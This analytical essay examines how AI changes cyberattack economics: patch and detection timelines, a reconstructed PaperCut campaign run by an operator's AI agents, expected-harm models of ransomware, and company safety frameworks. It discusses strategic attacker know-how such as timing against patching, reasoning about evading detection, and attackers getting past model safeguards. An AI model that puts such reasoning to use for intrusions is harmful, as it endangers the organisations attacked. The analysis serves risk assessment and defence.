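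Patching deadlines differ a lot within a single organisation. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal civilian agencies to patch certain flaws within three days, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. The criteria include whether the flaw is exposed to the internet and whether attackers can automate the exploit. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws had the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. A tool that cuts exploit development from five days to two would hardly matter for the 60%, but it would matter for the 1%, which are probably the flaws attackers most want.

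An attacker may also start before the defender can patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a blogger whose AI agents used a rough idea of the flaw to find an exploit well before the public patch. Until a patch exists, the defender can only detect the attack or rely on other protections, so patching faster doesn't help.

### How long do defenders take?

No single source measures all the relevant times, and security vendors produce most of the figures. The best source on patching is Verizon's annual breach report, which draws on police forces and national response teams as well as companies. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, and fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws.

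The rating agency Moody's found that organizations took a median of 87 days to patch known exploited flaws and 107 days to patch others, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the newest figures on attackers' speed, which come from Rapid7, a seller of vulnerability management tools. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives detection times from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026), a round-up of mostly vendor research, includes a figure for how fast intruders spread.

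| Interval | Measurement | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to exploitation | 3 days on average, 71% within a week | Third quarter of 2026 | Pogorelec |
| Time to full patching | Median 43 days | November 2024 to October 2025 | Help Net Security |
| Disclosure to patching, known exploited flaws | Median 87 days | Two years to February 2026 | Poireault |
| First foothold to spread | Under 30 minutes | Published around August 2026 | THE Journal |
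| Intrusion to detection | Median 14 days, or 122 for espionage | 2025 | Kutscher |

The three-day average covers only the 43 flaws that attackers exploited in that quarter. Most flaws are never exploited. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, while more than 67,000 new flaws had been published by September, a ratio of roughly one to 500. Like other averages that count only successful attempts, this one could fall either because attackers got faster or because they gave up on flaws that take longer to exploit.

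Mandiant's equivalent figure is minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch. The two figures probably differ because Mandiant includes flaws that attackers exploited in secret, and because a few very early cases can pull an average far down. Rapid7 reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days in 2025, which points towards faster exploitation.

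The patching figures vary even more. In the billion records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, the median time from detecting a vulnerable system to fixing it was nine days, far below 43 (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). An organisation with 1,000 affected machines may fix most of them in nine days and still need months for the last one, which would explain much of the difference. The nine-day figure may also cover only systems that were fixed.

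Abbasi also gives points on a survival curve, which are more useful than either median. Four weeks after a flaw entered CISA's catalogue, 35% of vulnerable systems were still open. About 9% formed a long tail with no fix expected. runZero quotes Verizon's finding that organisations at their best fix 30% to 40% of such cases in the first week after detecting them.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an attacker gains from faster exploits. If owners fix 35% of systems in the first week at a steady rate, 83% are still open on day 3 and 91% after a day and a half. An attacker who cuts exploit development from four weeks to three days would find 83% of systems open instead of 35%. Halving the three days adds only eight points, so most of the gain from speed against ordinary patching has already happened. But for an agency that meets a three-day deadline for its most urgent flaws,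 that halving determines whether the exploit arrives before the patch.

The detection figures show the same contrast. If detection has a constant rate and a median of 14 days, its average is about 20 days. An attack that takes two hours on average would then finish before detection 99.6% of the time, and doubling its speed would raise this to 99.8%. If defenders evicted intruders after an hour on average, the same doubling would raise the attacker's chance of finishing first from 33% to 50%. However, the 14-day median partly reflects attackers' choices, since a ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands money and a spy may stay quiet for months.

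Older data also suggest that attackers usually had time to spare. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) examined public records of hacking and malware incidents up to 2016. Discovery took 198 days on average in the 150 incidents with an exact figure, and defenders discovered only about a third within 60 days. In the four incidents that also had an exact time for the data theft, the theft came before discovery. But the records cover breaches that became public, so they leave out many attackers caught before any data left the network.

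### A campaign with timestamps

One real campaign shows which parts of an attack take time. GreyNoise, a security company that observes attackers through a network of sensors, reconstructed how an operator used hundreds of AI agents to attack PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. The agents ran a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex harness.

| Time (UTC, 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its security advisory |
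| 31 August, 14:44 | The operator starts work and downloads the advisory |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First real victim compromised |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's Windows domain |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass campaign begins, with 11 organisations compromised in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |

The agents needed just under four hours to develop a working exploit and use it on a real network, but about four days had already passed since the advisory. If the work had taken 12 hours, the campaign might have started eight hours later. At the patching rate above, owners would have patched about 2% of the vulnerable systems in that time, or around nine of the 440 that the operator compromised. The number of victims probably depended much less on the operator's speed than on how many owners had not patched after four days.

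The campaign also shows that a later stage can determine how long an attack takes. The operator compromised systems at 395 identified organisations but gained control of the domain, and with it the organisation's accounts, at only 12. At some victims, several days passed before the next step only because the operator did nothing. If three days pass between the first access and the next step, saving an hour on the first access shortens the attack by little more than 1%.

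Attackers seem to use AI less in these later stages. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 6.5% used Anthropic's models to move between machines inside a network, while 69% used them to develop tools such as malware. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to classify and sees only work done with its own models, so these shares may not hold for attackers in general. The accounts that used AI to move between machines had the highest average risk scores, and AI use inside networks became somewhat more common during the year.

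Spies may gain almost nothing by breaking in faster. Kutscher describes one kind of espionage malware that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Attackers who plan to stay that long gain little by getting in a day earlier, unless a patch is about to fix the vulnerability they plan to use.

Criminals have become faster without any change in hacking skill. The median time between one group first gaining access and handing it over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the fall to the first group installing the second group's tools during the initial infection. Defenders who relied on those eight hours no longer have them, even though neither group necessarily breaks in faster.

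### Practice targets that do not fight back

All of these calculations assume that an attack measured without a defender would go the same way with one. Most practice networks have nobody monitoring them, and the RAND trial's researchers have called for tests with active defenders. The PaperCut campaign suggests that speed carries over to real networks better than success does. The operator took control of one American high school's domain seven minutes after getting in, and the slowest of the 12 takeovers took 144 minutes. But these times cover only successful takeovers. The operator had not taken over the other 97% of victims when GreyNoise last checked, and the report does not separate failed attempts from victims the operator ignored.

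Ordinary protections also stopped at least one attack, when a Cloudflare web firewall blocked the operator. Such a firewall reduces the share of targets an attacker can reach and doesn't depend on acting faster than the attacker, so a faster version of the same attack would fail too.

### Does haste give the attacker away?

Speed helps an attacker only if the rate of detection rises proportionally less than the rate of compromise. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding before being detected. Doubling the attacker's speed raises that chance to 67% if detection depends only on elapsed time, for example because someone reviews the alerts at regular intervals. If each action risks triggering an alarm, doubling the speed also doubles the rate of alarms, and the chance stays at 50%. If each source accounts for half of the original detection rate, the chance rises to 57%. If the attacker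 also gets careless and the detection rate more than doubles, the chance falls below 50%.

After an alarm, the defender still has to respond before the attacker finishes. Farhang and Grossklags divide the defender's time into detection and reaction. The defender wins only if the two together are shorter than the time the attacker needs, which they call protection time. At the high school, a security team that received an alarm immediately but needed half an hour to respond would have been 23 minutes too late. Attacks this short can also make stealth less important, because the attacker doesn't have to stay hidden for long.

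Kutscher contrasts criminals who aim for immediate impact with spies who avoid detection for as long as possible. The median time to detection rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, which Mandiant attributes to spies and insiders who prefer stealthy, long-term access. Hand-over times show that criminals are speeding up, although they would have a reason to slow down if haste always led to quick detection.

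AI may also make attackers harder to detect. Guru and colleagues found that 84.4% of the banned accounts had used AI to evade defences, for instance by disguising malicious files or disabling security software. These requests are evidence of what attackers wanted, but not of whether the evasion worked. The best direct evidence of a trade-off is still StealthBench, where requiring stealth raised the cost of each success. Nobody seems to have measured how the chance of detection changes when the same agent attacks the same monitored network at different speeds.

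### Defenders with AI

If AI doubles the speed of both sides, the odds h/d stay the same. Defenders also have new tools. Google sells a defence product that uses its Gemini models, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the product as an answer to autonomous attacks. THE Journal reports that a system from the security company Palo Alto Networks found 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects in two months, nearly all of them previously unknown.

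Finding flaws faster does not necessarily mean closing them faster. If developers fix a flaw before anyone else knows about it, attackers have fewer targets, but once the flaw is published, every user has another patch to install. Published flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig, and Google's researchers suspect that attackers are using AI to turn patches and advisories into exploits. After an AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within seven.

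Defenders did not patch faster in the latest full year of data. Abbasi reports that cases linked to known exploited flaws grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, while the median time to close one stayed at nine days. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that Verizon's lead author, Alex Pinto, said patching faster was impossible at these volumes. Qualys, which sells automated patching, concludes that organisations need it. Its data mostly describe teams in which people approve each change, so they do not rule out faster patching with AI.

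It is also unclear how much of the recorded fall in exploitation times is due to AI. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) asserts that AI is cutting the time defenders have from months to hours, but its data are from 2025 and predate the strongest models. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. In the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 found operational use of AI in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked. The true share may be higher, because victims often cannot tell whether a person or an agent typed a command.

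### The slow attempts

A lower median time to compromise does not always mean that more attacks succeed. Suppose 60% of attacks take two hours, 40% take 20 hours, and the defender always reacts after eight hours. An AI tool that cuts the two-hour attacks to one hour halves the median, but the attacker still finishes before the defender reacts 60% of the time. A tool that instead cuts the 20-hour attacks to seven hours leaves the median at two hours, but the attacker now always finishes in time.

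Researchers can avoid this problem by applying a defender's reaction times to the individual results. If G(t) is the probability that the defender has not yet acted by time t, the attacker's chance of winning is

(1/n) × Σ G(tᵢ),

where n is the number of attempts and the sum covers the compromise times tᵢ. Failed attempts add nothing. This assumes that the defender's reaction time doesn't depend on how the attack is going and that attackers stop at the session limit.

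The table applies constant rates of reaction to the nine compromise times in the invented ten-attempt study.

| Defender's average time | People alone win | Team wins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defender | 30% | 60% | 2.0 |
| 4 hours | 12% | 19% | 1.6 |
| 1 hour | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.3 |

The team's advantage shrinks as the defender gets faster, because most of its extra successes took five hours or more. Against the one-hour defender, a tool that cut one two-hour success to 30 minutes would help the team more than all five of its later successes combined.

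## When do cheaper intrusions raise risk more than a higher success rate?

A defender's speed affects how many attempts succeed, but total harm also depends on how many attempts attackers make, and that depends partly on what each attempt costs them:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × harm per success.

Doubling any one of the four factors doubles the harm. But the success rate can't go above 100%, while the number of attempts can grow many times over if they become cheap enough.

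Suppose an attacker has $10,000 to spend, each attempt costs $100, and 40% of attempts succeed. The table compares raising the success rate to 60% with cutting the cost of an attempt to $10.

| | Attempts | Intrusions | Cost per success | Chance against one target, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per attempt, 40% succeed | 100 | 40 | $250 | 40% |
| $100 per attempt, 60% succeed | 100 | 60 | $167 | 60% |
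| $10 per attempt, 40% succeed | 1,000 | 400 | $25 | 40% |

At $100 per attempt, even a perfect success rate would yield only 100 intrusions. Cutting the cost by a third, to $67, produces the same 60 intrusions as the higher success rate. But if the attacker wants one particular network and can try only once, only the higher success rate helps.

The 400 intrusions assume that money is the only thing the attacker can run out of. More generally,

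attempts = the smallest of B/c, H/a and T,

where B is the money available, c is the cost of an attempt, H is the operator-hours available, a is the operator-hours per attempt, and T is the number of suitable targets. If each attempt also needs an hour of attention and the attacker has 200 hours, the $10 attempts yield 80 intrusions instead of 400. Any price cut below $50 per attempt would then be useless without a cut in operator-hours.

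### Nine models of expected harm

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the four-factor formula to nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. They split each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplied the steps' probabilities to get the success rate. Their baseline describes attackers who get no real benefit from AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws.

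Nine human experts made these estimates for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made estimates for all nine scenarios while playing five different security experts.

The humans' scenario was ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. A group of about ten people breaks in through a web application, steals data, encrypts the company's systems and demands money. The baseline harm is 10 groups × 200 attempts per group a year × a 6.4% success rate × $0.8 million per success, or $102 million a year. The success rate is the product of the probabilities of nine uncertain steps, including initial access (60%), running malicious code (50%) and the final encryption (80%). The harm per success consists of $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom, averaged over all victims, 30% of whom pay.

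Cost and operator-hours affect the risk estimate through the number of attempts a group can make in a year. Murray and colleagues found that labour limits this number but money hardly does, because tools and servers cost such a group only thousands of dollars a month. They assumed that half of all attempts fail after one person-day, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter run for ten and may succeed. That averages 4.25 person-days, which they rounded to five. Six people working full time could then make six attempts a week, or about 150 a year after halving the total to allow for poor coordination. Two other methods, based on past successes and on the group's need for regular income, gave 350 and 400, and they settled on 200.

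The next table shows Claude's estimates of the most likely values for this scenario with AI. "Late-2025 AI" could solve about half of Cybench and a few BountyBench tasks. "Saturating AI" could solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

| Factor | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Success rate | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
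| Harm per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected harm per year | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

The success rates and totals with AI are rough because they come from multiplying the most likely values, which do not combine exactly. The $102 million figure comes from the same method. In the paper's full simulation, the 90% range for late-2025 AI is $9 million to $1.7 billion.

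In this scenario, the success rate grows more than any other factor, 1.7-fold with late-2025 AI, while attempts per group grow by only 8%. Harm grows about 2.5-fold, so a study that measured only success rates would miss a good part of the increase. It would miss more with saturating AI, where the success rate grows 2.2-fold but harm grows almost sixfold, partly because the number of groups nearly doubles. Across the nine scenarios, no single factor consistently drove the change, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

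However, there are good reasons to doubt the small increase in attempts. In the ransomware scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or attempts, were up to 70% lower. The experts also estimated a much larger total increase in risk, in places more than ten times Claude's. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the factors that cheaper attacks would change most.

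Later events also suggest that volume can grow faster. The single operator of the PaperCut campaign took control of 12 organisations' domains, about as many successes as the baseline model gives a ten-person group in a year. Controlling a domain isn't the same as completing an extortion, but the operator had also gained access to hundreds of other organisations. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was succeeding in 87% of Cybench attempts, so the saturating AI is no longer far off on that benchmark.

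### Trying the same target again

Cheap attempts could also help an attacker who needs to get into one particular network and can try more than once. Ten independent tries, each with a 40% chance, would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. An attacker with a mediocre agent and a few hundred dollars could then get into almost any network where those odds held.

Attempts on the same network are rarely independent. If the network has no weakness that the agent can exploit, every attempt will fail. The agent may use the same approach each time. The defender may also notice the first attempt and block that way in before the next.

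An older test suggests how strong the dependence can be. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, about 25 times each on average, and it succeeded in 16% of runs. If every run had the same 16% chance, 25 failures in a row would happen about 1% of the time, so perhaps one challenge would have remained unsolved, but 38 did. Much of the gap arises because the challenges ranged from trivial to very hard, but the researchers also saw the model get stuck trying slight variants of one strategy.

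The table shows the results of ten tries when 40% of first tries succeed. The middle row assumes that the chance of success varies between targets according to a beta distribution, a common choice for modeling probabilities.

| Relation between tries on one target | Success within ten tries | Chance that the tenth works after nine failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.4% | 40% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 74% | 4% |
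| Same result every time | 40% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.5 between tries, making ten tries still raises the attacker's chance from 40% to 74%, more than raising the success rate of a single try to 60% would. But at $100 a try, the tenth try costs an average of $2,500 per success, compared with $250 for a first try on a new target, so only an attacker who needs this particular network would continue that long. Switching to a different model, or to a person, would probably make the tries less correlated.

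### Which targets become worth attacking?

A profit-seeking attacker has no reason to stop at a budget of $10,000 if the attacks pay for themselves. What matters then is whether a given target is worth an attempt. If G is the attacker's gain from a success, p the success rate and c the cost of an attempt, the attack pays when

p × G > c, or equivalently G > c/p.

The break-even gain equals the cost per success. In the opening example, it falls from $250 to $167 if the success rate rises, and to $25 if attempts become cheaper. The number of additional victims depends on how many targets would yield a gain between the old break-even point and the new one.

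Suppose 100 targets are worth $1,000 each to an attacker, 500 are worth $200 each, and 2,000 are worth $50 each. The attacker makes one attempt on every target worth attacking.

| | Targets attacked | Intrusions | Attacker's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per attempt, 40% succeed | 100 | 40 | $40,000 |
| $100 per attempt, 60% succeed | 600 | 360 | $120,000 |
| $10 per attempt, 40% succeed | 2,600 | 1,040 | $120,000 |

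Both improvements triple the attacker's income, but cheaper attempts create almost three times as many victims as the higher success rate. If each victim spends $1,000 on cleanup, that cost alone totals $1.04 million with cheaper attempts and $360,000 with the higher success rate. A higher success rate can also bring new targets within reach, as the middle row shows, so the number of victims can rise much faster than the success rate.

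The victim's loss can be far larger than the attacker's gain. In the ransomware scenario, a successful attack costs the victim and its insurers $815,000 on average, almost five times the $165,000 it yields in ransom. Lower attack costs can therefore lead to a lot of damage by making many more attacks worthwhile, even if those attacks are barely profitable.

A similar calculation gives the success rate a criminal group needs to break even. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that some ransomware groups spend at least $100,000 a month, though they doubt that it fits their scenario. At 200 attempts a year, this is $6,000 per attempt. The company that supplies the ransomware takes about 20% of each payment, which leaves the group $132,000 per technical success. The group then needs a success rate of at least 4.5%, not far below the assumed 6.4%. If it instead pays each of its ten members $30,000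 a year and spends another $60,000 a year on tools and servers, it needs only 1.4%.

These thresholds change for reasons unrelated to AI. In a survey by the security company Sophos that Murray and colleagues also cite, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in one year. If the average payment a group received halved, its break-even success rate would double, cancelling the benefit of an AI that halved its costs.

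### Profit, labour and hard targets

Criminals who can automate nearly everything come closest to this break-even model. They will attack any profitable target, so cheaper attacks mostly mean more victims. The estimates from Murray and colleagues partly fit this pattern. The total number of attacks grew most in the two scenarios where small operators attack small and medium-sized organisations, one using phishing and the other using purchased passwords to steal data. AI also increased the number of groups attacking small companies with ransomware, but hardly changed the number attacking large ones.

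A group short of skilled labour gains more from saving hours than from saving money. A higher success rate can also help such a group less than expected, because promising attacks take more time than those that fail early. Suppose AI doubles the share of attempts that run the full ten person-days, from 25% to 50%, and halves the share that fail on the first day. The average attempt then takes 6.5 person-days instead of 4.25. With the same labour, the group makes about a third fewer attempts, and its full-length attacks rise by 31% rather than doubling. If AI instead halves the person-days at every stage, the group makes twice as many attempts, including twice as many full-length attacks.

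A state that wants to penetrate one particular defence contractor or power company gains more from a higher success rate than from cheaper attempts. The highest-level attackers in the nine models have large institutions behind them, and in one scenario they aim to cut off about a million electricity customers, so saving a few thousand dollars makes no difference to them. If the state can make three independent attempts before the target shuts it out, raising the success rate of each from 10% to 20% increases its overall chance of getting in from 27% to 49%. Making each attempt ten times cheaper leaves that chance at 27%.

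Cheap computing can still help the state indirectly, because much of the work happens out of the target's sight. An agent can search a copy of the target's software for unknown flaws thousands of times without touching the target's network, and only the finished exploit has to work on one of the three tries. A lower cost per search then raises the success rate per attack, because the state can afford more searches.

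### Which stage of an attack is expensive?

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their framework around the cost of each stage of an attack. They distinguish two ways AI can help attackers. Capability uplift lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, so in the harm formula it mainly affects the number of attackers and the success rate. Throughput uplift makes attacks faster or more numerous, so it mainly affects the number of attempts. They mainly argue that AI is most dangerous where it removes a stage that used to be too expensive or difficult for most attackers, such as finding an unknown software flaw, which can take experts months.

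The framework has four stages:

1. Researchers collect a set of representative attacks, which they update as attackers change their methods. Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. They look for bottlenecks in each attack, judging every stage by the time, effort and knowledge it requires and by how hard it is to repeat on many targets.
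3. They design tests of whether an AI can reduce those costs.
4. They run the tests and combine the results into an overall score for the change in cost.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises AI companies to look for bottlenecks in hacking operations where AI could meaningfully help attackers.

A bottleneck can matter because it is expensive or because attackers often fail there, and a simple formula combines the two. If stage i costs cᵢ each time an attacker reaches it and succeeds with probability pᵢ, then

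cost per success = Σ cᵢ / (pᵢ × pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₙ),

where n is the last stage. An early stage is expensive because the attacker pays for it in many attacks that fail later. With the baseline probabilities in the ransomware scenario, and the steps taken in order, each dollar spent on initial access adds $15.60 to the cost of a success. A dollar spent on the final encryption adds only $1.25. An AI that saves an hour on initial access is therefore worth about 12 times as much to the attacker as one that saves an hour at the end.

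Better reliability helps most at the steps that fail most often. With the same probabilities, running malicious code works 50% of the time, so a tool that made it always work would double the overall success rate. Making data collection always work would raise that rate by only 11%, because it already works 90% of the time.

The framework is about cost, but the published test results are mostly success rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (staying hidden and untraceable), 30% in malware development, 11% in gathering information and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers used results like these to chart potential cost reductions, but did not report how many hours or dollars the model would save a person.

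Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of early 2025 gave attackers more speed and scale rather than fundamentally new abilities. If they were right, success rates on hard challenges were a poor guide to the risk at the time, because the model, which solved none of the 12 hardest, could still help attackers work faster and at larger scale.

### Cost in company safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Murray and colleagues describe the usual approach as a set of if-then rules, in which a company applies certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Cost can be part of such a rule only if the company counts doing something cheaply as a capability.

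The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows this approach. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover cyberattacks among other risks. To set them, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities the model would need. This general definition mentions the model's capabilities and the severity of the harm, but not the price or number of attacks. The April version also introduces a lower tier for significant but less severe risks, and this tier so far does not include cyberattacks.

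The rules for repeating an assessment are also based on ability. After a model's first release, Google reassesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. A tenfold price cut on the same model would not seem to meet the first condition, although in the opening example it would produce ten times as many intrusions.

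Cost still has some influence. The company says it tries to test models with an appropriate amount of computing power, so an attack that is possible only with a very large budget may count. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers how widely it will release the model and how often related incidents have occurred. Incident counts would reflect cheaper attacks only after those attacks had happened.

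Murray and colleagues suggest that regulators could set thresholds based on expected harm, such as dollars of damage per year, instead of capability. A price cut, a faster agent and a higher success rate would then all be measured on the same scale. The estimates are currently too uncertain to enforce such thresholds. They range from $9 million to $1.7 billion for a single scenario, a factor of about 200, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. A more practical step would be to keep the capability thresholds and require a new assessment whenever the cost per success on a fixed set of targets falls by, say, a factor of ten.

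### What could keep the volume down?

Besides breaking in, ransomware groups have to negotiate, launder the money and avoid the police. The human experts in the ransomware study said the hardest barrier to entry is often social. LockBit, once the largest ransomware organisation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they know the group's name. Claude's estimates of attempts stayed low for similar reasons, including the greater risk of detection and the need for people to check the AI's work.

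The effect of such a limit depends on whether it applies to attempts or to successes. If a group has the infrastructure for only 100 attempts, cheaper attempts don't help it, but a higher success rate still does. If it can handle only 40 ransom negotiations, it gains little from additional intrusions, whether they come from cheaper attempts or a higher success rate, except that it can pick the richest victims. The group could also sell the access it can't use. One of the nine scenarios describes brokers who sell access for a living, so a limit on one group's negotiations does not necessarily limit the number of victims.

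Access to AI is another possible limit. The nine models assume that attackers can use an AI's full abilities, by getting past its safeguards or running an open-weight model. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets such access. Strong safeguards would lower that probability for the leading closed models. But the PaperCut operator used an open-weight DeepSeek model, and such models can be cheaper per exploit than closed ones.

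Attackers could also run out of targets. In the opening example, if each target can be attacked only once, cheap attempts yield more intrusions than the higher success rate as long as there are more than 150 suitable targets. Ransomware groups have far more than that. Murray and colleagues found no shortage of potential victims, because there are tens of millions of small and medium-sized companies and many are slow to patch. Far fewer targets have any single flaw, though, and several attackers with cheap agents may compete for the same unpatched systems. A tenfold fall in price would then produce fewer than ten times as many victims.

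Defence can get cheaper too, but the nine models leave this out on the assumption that attackers adopt AI faster. If the cost of an attempt fell to $10, defenders would have to reduce the success rate from 40% to 4% to restore the original cost per success of $250. They could also make each attempt more expensive, for instance by forcing the attacker to use more steps, or reduce the gain from a success. Good backups reduce the gain, since a company that can restore its own systems has less reason to pay a ransom. Rodriguez and colleagues propose judging defences by the costs they impose on attackers, which would make it possible to compare a firewall with a safeguard built into an AI model. But every organisation has to adopt its own defences, and an attacker who will accept any target can concentrate on those that haven't done so.

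AI companies may be selling their models below cost, and prices could rise. If the $10 attempt became a $100 attempt again, the attacker in the opening example would lose the whole advantage. Criminals who make thousands of attempts on low-value targets would suffer most, because nearly all their costs are for computing. A ransomware group would be affected much less. Even if the estimated $145 for a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy practice network rose tenfold, it would be only about a quarter of the $6,000 such a group might now spend on each attempt. For these groups, AI is cheap mainly compared with skilled people, and a change in model prices alone is unlikely to reverse that.
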